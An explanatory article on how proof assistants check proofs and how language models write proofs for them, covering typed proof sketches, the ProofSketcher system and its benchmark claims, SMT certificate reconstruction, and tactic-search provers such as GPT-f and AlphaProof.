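# Typed proof sketches and full tactic scripts: how language models write proofs for proof assistants, and what checking guarantees

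## What are proof assistants, kernels, tactic scripts and proof sketches?

A proof assistant is a computer program for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language and checking the proofs mechanically. The best known today are Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq). Mathematicians use them to settle doubts about long arguments, and engineers use them to prove that software and chips meet a specification. The landmarks listed in *50 years of proof assistants* (2025), a history of the field by one of its builders, include Georges Gonthier's 2005 Coq proof of the four colour theorem and CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the programs it produces behave as their source code specifies.

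Writing such proofs by hand is slow, and language models now do a good deal of the writing. Using them makes sense because a wrong proof fails the check, so a model's mistakes do little harm. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, compare this to cryptography, where one party produces a certificate and another verifies it. The search for a proof can be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable, provided that a small trusted program checks the result.

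A model can write a complete list of commands, or an outline with gaps to be filled later. The difference is easiest to see on a small theorem.

### One theorem, on paper and in Lean

The theorem is that n(n+1) is even for every natural number n. A proof by induction shows more of how a proof assistant works than the quick proof, which is that one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

For n = 0 the product is 0, which is even. Now suppose that k(k+1) is even, so that k(k+1) = 2m for some m. Then

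(k+1)(k+2) = k(k+1) + 2(k+1) = 2m + 2(k+1) = 2(m+k+1),

which is even too. So the claim passes from each number to the next, and it holds for all of them.

Here is the same argument as a complete Lean script:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem product_even (n : ℕ) : ∃ m, n * (n + 1) = 2 * m := by
  induction n with
  | zero => exact ⟨0, rfl⟩
  | succ k ih =>
    obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ih
    use m + k + 1
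    linarith
```

The first line loads Mathlib, the library that the Lean community maintains. Mathlib had 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions in March 2026, according to Freer and Subramanian. The second line names the theorem and states that for any natural number n there exists an m with n(n+1) = 2m. The word `by` marks the start of a list of tactics.

A tactic is a command that transforms the current goal into simpler goals or closes it. A goal consists of some assumptions and a statement to prove from them. Logicians write it Γ ⊢ φ, where Γ is the set of assumptions and φ the statement; Barendregt and Wiedijk, in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, read the sign ⊢ as "derivable from". Jana, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *ProofBridge*, describe a Lean proof as a series of states, each a list of open goals. The first state holds one goal, the theorem itself, and the proof is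 finished when no goal is left. In the script above, this happens as follows:

- `induction n with` replaces the one goal by two, the case of zero and the step from k to k + 1.
- `exact ⟨0, rfl⟩` closes the zero case. It supplies 0 as the number m, and `rfl` proves the equation because both sides compute to the same value.
- `succ k ih` opens the second case. The name `ih` stands for the induction hypothesis, that some m satisfies k(k+1) = 2m.
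- `obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ih` unpacks that hypothesis into an actual number `m` and an equation `hm`.
- `use m + k + 1` proposes the number that the new case needs. What remains is the equation (k+1)(k+1+1) = 2(m+k+1).
- `linarith`, a tactic for linear arithmetic, closes it. It multiplies everything out, treats k² as one more unknown, and finds that the equation follows from `hm`.

This is a full tactic script because it leaves no step unproved. It is a little opaque because the equation that `linarith` proves doesn't appear in the text, so readers have to run Lean or work it out to see it.

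### From the script to the kernel

None of those lines reaches the part of Lean that decides whether the theorem holds. According to Lean's language reference, a parser first turns the source text into syntax trees, and the elaborator then translates these into Lean's core type theory, a much simpler language in which everything is explicit. Lean is bearable to write because the elaborator infers the types that the author left out, works out which addition a plus sign stands for, and runs the tactics. The elaborator outputs a proof object, which is the whole proof written in the core language.

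In Lean a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a term of that type. In an example from Freer and Subramanian, `h` is a proof of "p and q", and `And.intro h.right h.left` is a proof of "q and p" because it pairs the two halves of `h` in the other order. The proof object for the parity theorem is a larger term of the same sort, a function that takes any n and returns a number m together with a proof of the equation. The induction becomes a call to a primitive rule for the natural numbers, since the core language has no pattern matching or recursive definitions. Wiedijk (2012), in *A Synthesis of the Procedural and Declarative Styles of Interactive Theorem Proving*, puts proof objects at roughly ten times the size of the text that a user writes.

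The kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects proofs. Lean's kernel checks that the proof object has the type that the theorem states. It does not search, check whether recursive functions terminate, or solve for missing pieces of a formula. The elaborator must deal with the last two beforehand. Freer and Subramanian put the C++ kernel at about 8,000 lines.

Because of this division, tactics don't have to be correct. A bug in `linarith` can waste the user's time, but it can't get a false theorem accepted, since the kernel still checks whatever `linarith` produces. A bug in the kernel itself, however, could let a false theorem through.

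### LCF and the de Bruijn criterion

Proof assistants have two established ways to keep the trusted part small, which Paulson (2022) compares in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*.

Robin Milner's first proof checker, Stanford LCF of 1972, ran short of memory because it built a data structure for every proof, on a machine that dozens of researchers shared and that could address little more than a megabyte. For its successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to keep the theorems and discard the proofs. Gordon, in *From LCF to HOL*, compares this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the early steps to make room for later ones.

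But a program that just stores theorems could store a false one. Milner prevented this by making "theorem" an abstract data type in ML, a programming language that he and two assistants designed for the job. The type's only predefined values are axioms, and its only operations are rules of inference. To get B as a theorem, code has to apply the right rule to two existing theorems, A and "A implies B". ML's type checker rejects code that tries to make a theorem any other way, so only the kernel can create theorems, however long or badly written the code around it is. The HOL family of proof assistants and Isabelle descend from this design. The word "tactic" also comes from this project, where Milner used it for a function that carries out a strategy for splitting a goal into subgoals.

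The alternative is the de Bruijn criterion, named after N. G. de Bruijn, whose Automath was the pioneering system for checking proofs by computer. A proof assistant meets the criterion if a small independent program can check its proofs, which in practice means storing the low-level proof in full. Someone who distrusts the proof assistant can then write their own checker and trust only that and the logic. Rocq and Lean both work this way, and programmers have written further kernels for Lean in Rust and in Lean itself. ammkrn's *What is the kernel?* notes that an exporter writes Lean's proofs to a file for these outside checkers. An LCF-style system doesn't have to keep proof objects, but a sceptic then has no file to check and must trust its kernel.

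Paulson points out that neither design checks whether a person can follow the script. A second checker will not reassure a mathematician who distrusts computers, because it is more code. Paulson therefore wants proofs to be legible too, with the intermediate claims written out. The parity script falls slightly short of this standard, and longer scripts can be much worse.

### Commands or claims

Wiedijk distinguishes two main styles of writing formal proofs. In the procedural style, the user gives commands that act on goals, as in the script above. In the declarative style, the user writes a chain of intermediate claims, much as in a textbook, and the system reports the steps it cannot justify.

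Wiedijk's procedural example is the formula 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n+1)/2, which is closely related to the parity theorem. Its entire proof in the proof assistant HOL Light is `INDUCT_TAC THEN ASM_REWRITE_TAC[NSUM_CLAUSES_NUMSEG] THEN ARITH_TAC`. These commands do induction, rewrite with a fact about sums, and finish with arithmetic. The proof is short but contains no equations, so a reader has to run it to learn what is true after the second command.

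The leading declarative languages are Mizar, which Andrzej Trybulec created, and Isar, the structured language of Isabelle. *A comparison of Mizar and Isar* (Wenzel and Wiedijk, 2002) uses both languages to write Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. The Mizar text takes a prime p that divides n! + 1 and assumes that p ≤ n. It then states that p divides n! and therefore divides 1, which is a contradiction. Each claim cites the library facts that support it. A mathematician who has never used Mizar can follow most of the proof.

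Wiedijk finds advantages in both styles. Declarative proofs are easier to read and maintain, and they depend less on the particular system. Procedural proofs don't require the author to write out every intermediate statement, and the systems that use them tend to have stronger automation.

### Proof sketches and holes

Wiedijk introduced the term "formal proof sketch" in the early 2000s, based on how the Mizar checker reports errors. Mizar checks a text to the end, even after it finds an error, and marks each step it could not justify. A formal proof sketch is a text whose only errors are these unjustified steps. Its grammar and structure are correct, and adding more text would remove the remaining errors. Wenzel and Wiedijk's sketch of Euclid's proof has six such errors and matches the informal version almost line for line.

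Wiedijk's *Ten Formal Proof Sketches* shows the informal proof, the sketch and the finished formal proof together. The sketch for the irrationality of √2 has eight gaps, and it goes from a² = 2b² to "a² is even" to "a is even" with nothing in between. The finished version has to add that b is not zero, derive a² = 2b² from √2 = a/b, justify the algebra step by step, and cite a library fact nearly everywhere.

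Isar does stop at the first error, so its users need another device. They write `sorry`, a fake proof that Isabelle accepts provisionally. Lean has the same word for the same purpose. A gap of this kind is a hole: a place in the proof with a known goal and no proof yet. Here is the second case of the parity theorem again, this time with its two intermediate equations stated and left open:

```lean
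  | succ k ih =>
    obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ih
    have h1 : (k + 1) * (k + 1 + 1) = k * (k + 1) + 2 * (k + 1) := by
      sorry
    have h2 : k * (k + 1) + 2 * (k + 1) = 2 * (m + k + 1) := by
      sorry
    exact ⟨m + k + 1, h1.trans h2⟩
```

The keyword `have` states and names a claim that later lines can use. The last line chains the two equations together. Lean accepts this text with a warning that the theorem depends on `sorry`. It has checked that both claims are well formed and that together they yield the result, but not that they are true. The sketch still passes if `2 * (k + 1)` is replaced by `3 * (k + 1)` in both places, although both claims are then false and the holes can't be filled.

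In the correct version, the tactic `ring`, which proves algebraic identities, fills the first hole, and `linarith` fills the second. The sketch was already a tactic script that stated its claims and left two unproved, and filling the holes makes it a full script. So in Lean, sketches and full scripts differ only in how many intermediate claims the author writes down and how many of those are still unproved. A typed sketch also declares the kind of each step, so that a program can compute the remaining obligations.

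Wiedijk had already seen that the procedural and declarative styles overlap. An unfinished Mizar proof with seven unjustified steps is very like an unfinished Coq proof with seven open subgoals, and the statements in the goals of a procedural proof are in practice much the same as those a declarative author would have written. Wiedijk used this to build a tool that converts existing HOL Light proofs into declarative ones of similar size. Lean allows both styles. *ProofAug* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists it beside Isabelle as a system where declarative proofs are common, but a Lean proof can also be just a sequence of commands.

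### Benchmarks, hammers and pass@k

Researchers compare provers on fixed collections of formal statements. Six recur in this field:

- miniF2F has 488 problems at the level of high-school competitions, half of them for testing.
- PutnamBench draws on the Putnam, a North American mathematics competition for undergraduates.
- ProofNet collects theorems and exercises from undergraduate textbooks.
- FATE-X consists of advanced algebra problems, at or beyond the level of doctoral qualifying exams.
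- FormalQualBench covers theorems at about the level of those exams across several fields.
- Formal Conjectures is Google DeepMind's collection of conjectures stated in Lean, many of them open when they went in.

A hammer can prove some goals without a language model. It sends a goal to automatic provers and rebuilds their answer as a proof the kernel can check. Isabelle's hammer is called Sledgehammer. In *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, which brought Wiedijk's sketches to language models, Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (2022) ran Sledgehammer on whole miniF2F problems with five automatic provers and a two-minute limit. It solved 10.4% of the test problems, or 20.9% when they first tried eleven ordinary tactics on each problem. In their own method, they used Sledgehammer on the small goals inside a sketch, where a hammer is more useful.

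Language models are usually scored by pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k independent attempts. The measure suits formal proofs because the checker identifies the successful attempt, so no human has to read the failures. More attempts also raise the score. If a model has a 5% chance of proving a theorem on each try, its chance of at least one success in 32 tries is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. Readers therefore learn little about which model is better by comparing one model's pass@32 with another's pass@1.

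The number of attempts is only a rough measure of computation, since one attempt can be much longer than another, but large differences still matter. Liu and colleagues solved 61.9% of miniF2F's test problems in Isabelle with at most 1,700 queries per problem, while an earlier system, Subgoal-XL, needed 16,384 queries to reach 56.1%. Their result rose to 66.0% after they corrected the test set and allowed up to 2,100 queries. Jiang and colleagues had also found numerous errors in miniF2F, but kept the original statements so that their results would stay comparable with earlier ones.

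## How does a typed sketch turn into proof obligations?

In a Lean sketch, the elaborator works out the goal at each `sorry`, while a much smaller program does this for a typed sketch. The model writes its plan in a restricted language where every step has a declared kind, and the program applies fixed rules to turn each step into obligations. *ProofSketcher* (Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh, 2026) proposes a system of this kind. Its design is simple enough to work through by hand, though its benchmark results are hard to interpret.

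They object that full scripts give poor feedback. When a script fails to compile, the model gets either the tactic state at some point deep in the proof or just a timeout, and it may need many compute-heavy attempts to fix the problem. A typed sketch should instead fail at one identifiable step of the plan.

### The four phases of ProofSketcher

ProofSketcher starts from a theorem T and a set of assumptions Γ, stated in first-order logic with equality and linear integer arithmetic. First-order logic has the usual connectives and lets a formula quantify over objects such as numbers, but not over sets or functions. Linear integer arithmetic allows addition, comparison and multiplication by constants, but not products of two variables. With this restriction, algorithms can decide whether any statement in linear integer arithmetic is true.

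The language model first writes a sketch, using lemmas that a search step found in a library. A sketch is a tree in which each node contains a goal formula, a method tag (rewrite, split, induction or contradiction), the facts the step relies on, and its subgoals. If the model has no proof of a subgoal, it leaves a typed hole that specifies the formula still to be proved.

Next, the kernel expands each node into a finite set of obligations of the form Γ ⊢ φ. This step doesn't involve the language model. The expansion depends only on the node's tag and fields, so the same node always produces the same obligations.

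The kernel then has to discharge the obligations. It proves some itself, using rules for propositional logic, equality, and quantifiers with explicitly given instances, and sends others to an outside solver. The solver is a large program that may have bugs, so it must support its answer with a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a small checker can verify.

If an obligation fails, the kernel reports the node, the obligation and one of four causes: a missing lemma, a failed instantiation, an invalid rewrite or an unsatisfied precondition. The model edits only that node and its direct subgoals. Unchanged nodes keep their cached proofs, so a repair can take little compute if the rest of the plan was right. After R rounds without success, the system rejects the theorem.

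### The expansion rules

Each tag has its own rule:

| Tag | Statement to prove | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| split on c | Γ ⊢ φ | Γ, c ⊢ φ and Γ, ¬c ⊢ φ |
| rewrite s to t | Γ ⊢ φ[s] | Γ ⊢ s = t and Γ ⊢ φ[t] |
| induction on n | Γ ⊢ ∀n φ(n) | Γ ⊢ φ(0) and Γ, φ(k) ⊢ φ(k+1), where k is a new variable |
| contradiction | Γ ⊢ φ | Γ, ¬φ ⊢ ⊥ |

Here φ[s] is a formula with the term s at a marked place, φ[t] is the same formula with t in its place, and ⊥ is a statement that is always false. Kommuru and colleagues write out the rule for split and describe the rule for rewrite in words. They give no rule for induction or contradiction, so the table uses the standard ones from logic, with induction over the natural numbers.

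In the induction rule, k must not already occur in Γ, because otherwise the rule would allow proofs of false statements. Suppose that Γ contains the assumption k = 0, and let φ(n) be the claim n ≤ 1. Then φ(0) holds, and φ(k+1) holds because k + 1 = 1. A kernel that did not pick a new variable would therefore accept a proof that every natural number is at most 1.

Rewriting can go wrong in a similar way. The assumption i = 0 doesn't justify turning the sum of i from 1 to n into a sum of zeros, because the i under the sum sign is a different variable. *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of single proof steps, deals with this in the small language designed for proving the steps. The ordinary `rewrite` command can't change anything inside a limit, sum or set definition, and separate commands handle those. The checker accepts a rewrite of a summand only if the rule's condition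 has been established for every index in the range.

Xie and colleagues also publish a complete set of expansion rules for a different choice of steps, modelled on how textbooks present proofs. Write G for the current goal:

- "We have P" produces the obligation Γ ⊢ P, and P joins the assumptions for the rest of the proof.
- "It suffices to prove P" produces Γ, P ⊢ G, and the proof continues with P as its goal.
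- A nested proof of P produces its own obligations, after which P is available as a fact.
- The end of the proof produces Γ ⊢ G.

They also split compound claims. A chain a < b < c becomes three claims, a < b, b < c and a < c, so that a failure can be traced to one inequality. They ran this procedure on textbook solutions to 3,015 exercises in mathematical analysis, producing 26,116 obligations, about 8.7 per exercise.

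### The parity theorem, node by node

Here is a typed sketch of the theorem that n(n+1) is always even, in plain notation:

```
1  ∀n ∃m. n(n+1) = 2m                      induction on n
   2  ∃m. 0·(0+1) = 2m                     hole
   3  ∃m. (k+1)(k+2) = 2m                  rewrite (k+1)(k+2)
      assuming ∃m. k(k+1) = 2m                  to k(k+1) + 2(k+1)
      4  (k+1)(k+2) = k(k+1) + 2(k+1)      hole
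      5  ∃m. k(k+1) + 2(k+1) = 2m          hole
```

The induction rule turns node 1 into nodes 2 and 3, and the rewrite rule turns node 3 into nodes 4 and 5. The kernel therefore has three obligations to discharge.

Node 2 is the base case. The left side contains only constants and comes to 0, so m = 0 works.

Node 4 justifies the rewrite. It contains a product of two expressions in k, so it is outside linear arithmetic, but it follows from two laws. Multiplication is commutative, so (k+1)(k+2) = (k+2)(k+1). The distributive law (x+y)z = xz + yz, with x = k, y = 2 and z = k + 1, then gives (k+2)(k+1) = k(k+1) + 2(k+1). The kernel can check these steps with its equality rules as long as the node cites both laws and specifies the values to substitute in each.

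Node 5 still contains the product k(k+1), but the same product appears in the induction hypothesis. The translator can therefore replace it everywhere with a single unknown p. The solver receives

∃m. p = 2m ⊢ ∃m. p + 2(k+1) = 2m,

which is linear. If p = 2a, then m = a + k + 1 works. The replacement is safe because a statement that holds for every p also holds when p is k(k+1).

If the sketch leaves out the rewrite, node 3 is itself a hole. Its hypothesis contains k(k+1) and its goal contains (k+1)(k+2). These are different products, so the translator replaces them with two unknowns, p and q, and loses the connection between them. The solver then has to show that if p is even, q is even. That is false, for example when p = 0 and q = 1. These values don't disprove the theorem, because k(k+1) = 0 forces k = 0, and then (k+1)(k+2) is 2.

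The translator could keep the products instead, but the goal would then belong to nonlinear integer arithmetic, where no algorithm can decide every statement. Many solvers would still prove this goal because they multiply everything out first. Lean's `linarith` does the same, which is why the tactic script for this theorem needed no rewrite.

If the solver were purely linear, the kernel would report a failure at node 3, presumably as a missing lemma. The model could then add the rewrite and its two subgoals, and the base case would stay in the cache.

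### Why acceptance is sound

Call a rule valid if its conclusion holds whenever all of its obligations hold. Suppose that every rule is valid and that every obligation at the bottom of the tree has a proof. Then the theorem at the root holds, by induction on the sketch tree:

- A leaf is an obligation, and every obligation has a proof.
- Any other node has children whose trees are smaller than its own. By the induction hypothesis the children's statements hold, and since the node's rule is valid, its own statement holds too.

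The rules in the table are valid. Either c or ¬c is true, so a split covers every case. Replacing a term by an equal one doesn't change whether a formula is true. In classical logic, if ¬φ leads to a falsehood, then φ is true. The induction rule is the principle of induction.

Chaudhuri, Doligez and colleagues had already made this argument in *A TLA+ Proof System* (2008) for TLA+, a language in which engineers specify concurrent and distributed systems. A TLA+ proof is a hierarchy of claims, and a program called the Proof Manager turns it into independent obligations for several automatic provers. The rules are deterministic, as in ProofSketcher, and they reject a step whose goal has the wrong form before any prover runs. The Structural Soundness Theorem states that if a proof is complete and all its obligations are provable, then so is the theorem. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove it by going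 through every construct in the language. The proof must be complete because a step with an omitted proof is logically an extra assumption, as is an unfilled hole in a sketch.

For each theorem, the Proof Manager also writes a lemma stating that the obligations together imply the theorem, and Isabelle checks the lemma's proof. A bug in the expansion can therefore make a correct proof fail, but it can't get a false theorem accepted. The Proof Manager could still mistranslate the theorem's statement into Isabelle's language. ProofSketcher, by contrast, has its expansion code inside the trusted kernel, so an error such as reusing an old variable in an induction would go undetected.

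Soundness doesn't guarantee that a sketch of a true theorem will lead to a proof. For example, suppose a sketch uses induction to prove that the sum of the first n odd numbers is always a perfect square. The induction step must show that adding the next odd number to some square gives another square, but the hypothesis doesn't specify which square. The usual remedy is to prove the stronger claim that the sum is n². This changes the goal at the top of the induction and the base case, so editing only the failed node would not help. Chaudhuri and colleagues likewise warn that an unprovable step may force changes to other steps and waste work already done on them.

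### What else must be correct

Outside solvers for this work are usually SMT solvers, which combine logical reasoning with procedures for arithmetic and other theories. They work by refutation, showing that the assumptions and the negation of the goal can't all be true. For node 5, the solver receives p = 2a and the claim that p + 2(k+1) ≠ 2m for every m. A certificate can be as short as "choose m = a + k + 1", which reduces the inequality to p ≠ 2a and so contradicts the first assumption. Checking this choice of m takes a line of algebra, even though finding it may take a search.

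However, the certificate proves only the formula that the solver received, which may not mean the same as the obligation. Suppose a translator turns natural numbers into integers but omits the condition that they can't be negative. The solver could then produce a valid certificate that some m satisfies m + 1 = 0, though no natural number does. When Kommuru and colleagues describe their architecture, they list only the kernel, the certificate checker and the storage of proofs as trusted. In their discussion, they rightly add the translation layer, which they call a common source of subtle unsoundness.

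*Lean-SMT* (Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) shows how to avoid trusting the translator. Its Lean tactic translates a goal for the SMT solver cvc5, which returns a proof in its own format. The tactic then rebuilds this proof step by step as a Lean proof of the original goal, which Lean's kernel checks. If the translation has changed the meaning, the rebuilding fails or the kernel rejects the result. The meaning can change, for example, because SMT solvers assume that every type has at least one element, while Lean allows empty types. The statement "there is an x with x = x" is therefore always true in the solver but sometimes false in Lean. If a step in cvc5's proof needs a type to have an element and Lean can't establish that it does, Lean-SMT stops without producing a Lean proof.

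Rebuilding proofs takes a lot of work because the tactic needs a Lean counterpart for each rule the solver uses. The format has over 662 rules, and Lean-SMT supports about 200. One supported rule adds up a list of inequalities. For example, from a < b and c ≤ d, it derives a + c < b + d. This rule needs nine Lean theorems for the combinations of <, ≤ and =, plus a short program that picks the right theorem and converts integers to real numbers where the list mixes them. Another component, `poly_norm`, proves that two polynomial expressions are equal by expanding both. Node 4 of the parity sketch needs the same kind of reasoning.

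Because of these gaps in coverage, Lean-SMT sometimes can't use a correct certificate. On standard competition problems for solvers, it checked 15,271 of the 21,595 proofs that cvc5 produced, or 71%. Ethos, a C++ checker with a larger trusted base, checked 98%. Lean-SMT did much better on 5,000 problems generated by Isabelle's Sledgehammer, which are probably closer to the obligations in a proof sketch. cvc5 solved 2,868 of these, and Lean-SMT checked all but two of the proofs. Rebuilding took less than a second for 98% of them. Kommuru and colleagues worry that checking certificates can take up most of the running time, but these figures suggest that this would be rare for small goals.

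*Hint-Based SMT Proof Reconstruction* (2026) relies even less on the solver. Its Lean tactic, QuerySMT, uses hints from cvc5 to suggest a self-contained Lean script that the user can read and edit.

ProofSketcher's cache is another possible weak point. Kommuru and colleagues identify a cached node by its goal, method, inputs and hints. If "inputs" doesn't include the local assumptions, the cache is unsound, because the two branches of a split have the same goal under different assumptions. For example, a sketch could split the false claim that x + |x| = 0 for every integer x into the cases x ≤ 0 and x > 0. The solver can prove the first case. If the cache then supplies that proof for the second, the kernel accepts the false claim. The TLA+ tools keep a fingerprint of every obligation they have proved, according to *The TLA+ Toolbox* (2019), and an obligation in TLA+ includes its assumptions.

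### How detailed should a sketch be?

A sketch that is too coarse produces large obligations and leaves the solver to find the mathematical ideas. One that is too fine becomes a tactic script in another notation, and the model has to do the low-level bookkeeping itself. Kommuru and colleagues recommend recording roughly why each step should work, with its method and lemmas, and leaving the rest to the kernel and the solver. In the parity sketch, the model has to supply the induction and the rewrite because a linear solver would find neither, but it can leave out the choice of m in node 5.

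The right size of a step therefore depends on the solver. *TLA+ Proofs* (2012) describes how TLA+ users find it by trial and error, splitting each step until one of the automatic provers can close it. Chaudhuri and colleagues illustrate this with Cantor's theorem, which states that no function f from a set S to the subsets of S reaches every subset. Their provers timed out on the main step, so the researchers defined T as the set of all z in S that are not in f(z), and claimed that f never takes the value T. The provers accepted this without further detail, since finding T was the only hard part. *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation* (2025) uses a language model to split claims.

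Most textbook steps are much too large for automation alone, at least in analysis. Xie and colleagues translated their 26,116 obligations into Lean, where a range of standard tactics together closed 11.2% of them. A built-in solver for their own small language closed 10.9%. A system like ProofSketcher, where the model writes the plan and automation proves the obligations, would have to break most of these steps down further. Competition algebra may be easier for solvers, since analysis involves many limits and convergence conditions.

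Language models do far better on the same steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol closed 87.9% of a sample of 280 steps within eight attempts, although it proved only 21.4% of the complete exercises the steps came from. Each step came with the earlier results of a correct textbook solution as assumptions, so the model didn't have to plan the proof, and its success doesn't show that it could have solved the exercises by sketching. Every step in a proof also has to succeed. If failures were independent, a model that closed 88% of steps would close all nine steps of a typical exercise only about 32% of the time.

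### ProofSketcher's benchmark results

LeanDojo is a benchmark of theorems from Mathlib, and ReProver is the prover that came with it. Kommuru and colleagues report the following pass rates.

| Benchmark (test set) | ProofSketcher | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | DeepSeek-Prover | ReProver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 92.21% | 88.93% | 50.00% | 26.64% |
| LeanDojo | 58.25% | – | – | 51.20% |
| ProofNet | 44.62% | 37.10% | – | 13.98% |

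By these percentages, ProofSketcher solved 225 of the 244 miniF2F test problems and 83 of the 186 from ProofNet. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 217 and 69, so ProofSketcher leads by 8 and 14 problems.

Readers can't tell how much of this comes from the sketches. Kommuru and colleagues don't name the language model that wrote them, and they give no sampling budget or value for R. They don't test the same model on full scripts, which would be the most important comparison, and they release no code. They chart the average number of model calls per theorem, but readers can infer little about the cost without knowing which model was used.

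The choice of model and the number of attempts can easily produce differences of this size. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) reports that its 671-billion-parameter model solved 61.9% of the miniF2F test problems with one attempt per problem, 82.4% with 32 and 88.9% with 8,192. Its 7-billion-parameter model solved 82.0% with 8,192. The ProofNet figure of 37.1% took 1,024 attempts per problem, and *DeepSeek-Prover* (2024) reports that the older model needed 65,536 to reach its 50.0%. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 also doesn't represent full scripts well, because part of its training data consisted of proofs assembled from sketches.

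The miniF2F scores may not cover the same problems. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* used a revised version of the benchmark with one further correction to the test set, whereas Kommuru and colleagues specify only "miniF2F (Lean4)". *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) identifies statements in the original benchmark that are unprovable and others that are easier than the competition problems they formalize. Every prover it tested scored lower on its corrected version.

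The table also leaves out stronger systems that were available when ProofSketcher appeared in April 2026. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists several miniF2F results from 2025, including 92.6% for Goedel-Prover-V2 at 1,024 attempts, 95.9% for Delta-Prover at 16,384, and 99.6% for Seed-Prover, which solved all but one problem. Two months after ProofSketcher, *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reported 93.0% at 2,048 attempts without a repair step. So 92.21% was a good score but not a record, and a model could reach it without typed sketches or local repair.

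More basically, it is unclear how ProofSketcher could run on these benchmarks. Its logic is first-order, and its only built-in arithmetic is linear arithmetic on integers. The kernel rules that Kommuru and colleagues list don't include induction, although induction is one of the four tags. ProofNet covers real and complex analysis, abstract algebra and topology, where many Lean statements quantify over functions, sets or whole types of structure, such as all groups.

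Some of them have first-order versions. To send a theorem about groups to cvc5, Mohamed and colleagues first replace Lean's notion of a group with explicit assumptions about an operation, an identity and inverses. They use a separate tool, Lean-auto, for most of this work, and note that such reductions can't cover everything Lean can express. Kommuru and colleagues don't describe a comparable step.

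Kommuru and colleagues count a problem as solved when "the kernel" accepts a replayable proof. If this means ProofSketcher's own kernel, then somebody had to translate each Lean statement into first-order logic, and a mistake could have made a problem easier or even trivial. If it means Lean's kernel, then a program had to convert ProofSketcher's proofs into Lean's core language. They explain neither conversion, so it is unclear which statements their system proved.

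## How do language models write complete tactic scripts?

A model that writes a full tactic script can't leave gaps for a solver, so it has to choose the right lemmas, get the syntax right and keep track of a goal that changes with every line. Provers of this kind differ mainly in how often they run the proof assistant. Some run it after every tactic, some run it only on the finished script, and others let the model revise its script after each run.

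### One tactic at a time

*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) introduced GPT-f, an early prover built on a language model. GPT-f worked in Metamath, a very simple proof language in which every step applies an earlier theorem and specifies what to substitute for its variables. To prove 3 + 2 = 5, for example, the model can use the theorem that two things equal to a third are equal to each other. It then has to supply the third thing, 4 + 1, which isn't in the goal. Polu and Sutskever hoped that language models would be good at inventing such terms, since conventional automation is bad at it.

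The model's first guess is often wrong, so GPT-f searches for a proof. It keeps a tree of goals and a queue of those still open. It takes the goal at the head of the queue, samples 32 steps for it from the model, and runs them through the checker. Each valid step adds its new goals to the tree and the queue. In the standard setting, the search stops without a proof after expanding 128 goals.

The order of the queue matters a great deal, because the tree grows much faster than any search can explore it. GPT-f puts first the goals it reached by the steps the model considered most probable. If the steps a₀, a₁, …, a_{L−1} led from the theorem to a goal through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_{L−1}, the score of that goal is

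log p(a₀ | s₀) + log p(a₁ | s₁) + … + log p(a_{L−1} | s_{L−1}),

where p(a | s) is the probability that the model gives to step a in state s. Every term is negative, so goals deep in the tree tend to score badly and the search stays close to the theorem. *BFS-Prover* (2025), a later system for Lean, corrects for this by dividing the sum by L^α, with α between 0 and 1. Compare a path of two steps with probability 0.5 each and a path of six steps with probability 0.7 each. The sums are −1.39 and −2.14, so with α = 0 the search continues the short path. With α = 1 the scores are −0.69 and −0.36, and it continues the long one.

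GPT-f proved 56.2% of the theorems in its test set by running 32 searches per theorem and expanding up to 256 goals in each search. The best earlier system proved 21.2%.

With tactic search, the model doesn't have to predict the proof state. In the parity proof, for example, Lean displays the equation that remains after `use m + k + 1`, and the model only has to suggest one tactic for it, such as `linarith`, which is a fairly obvious choice.

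### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover for Lean, is the most developed published system of this type. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe how they adapted it from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A network with 3 billion parameters reads the current tactic state as text, suggests tactics, and estimates how many more the proof will need.

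The search makes many passes through the tree. On each pass it starts at the theorem and, in each state s, follows the tactic a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c(s) · π(a | s)^(1/τ) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (N(s,a) + 1).

Q(s,a) estimates how close tactic a brings the proof to completion. It equals γ^(T−1), where T is the estimated number of tactics left and γ is a discount factor, so it is 1 when one more tactic would finish the goal and smaller when more are needed. N(s,a) is the number of times the search has already tried a in state s, and the sum runs over all tactics tried there. π(a | s) is the probability the network assigns to a in state s, and the temperature τ sharpens or flattens this distribution. The second term therefore favours tactics that the network rates as probable but the search has rarely tried, and c(s) sets the weight of this term.

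When a pass reaches a state that the search hasn't expanded yet, the network samples new tactics and Lean runs them. AlphaProof discards the invalid ones and merges those that lead to the same state. It then sends the network's estimate for the new state back up the path, which changes the choices on later passes. The network samples more tactics for states that the search visits often.

Some tactics leave several goals, as `induction` does in the parity proof. AlphaProof treats each goal as a separate problem and prioritises the one it estimates to be hardest. This makes sense because proving the easy goals doesn't help if the hard one can't be proved.

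AlphaProof's network first learned to imitate the tactics in about 300,000 pairs of proof states and tactics from Mathlib. It then trained by trying to prove or disprove some 80 million Lean statements, which a Gemini model had translated from about a million problems in ordinary language. The translations didn't have to be faithful, since a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that is either provable or not.

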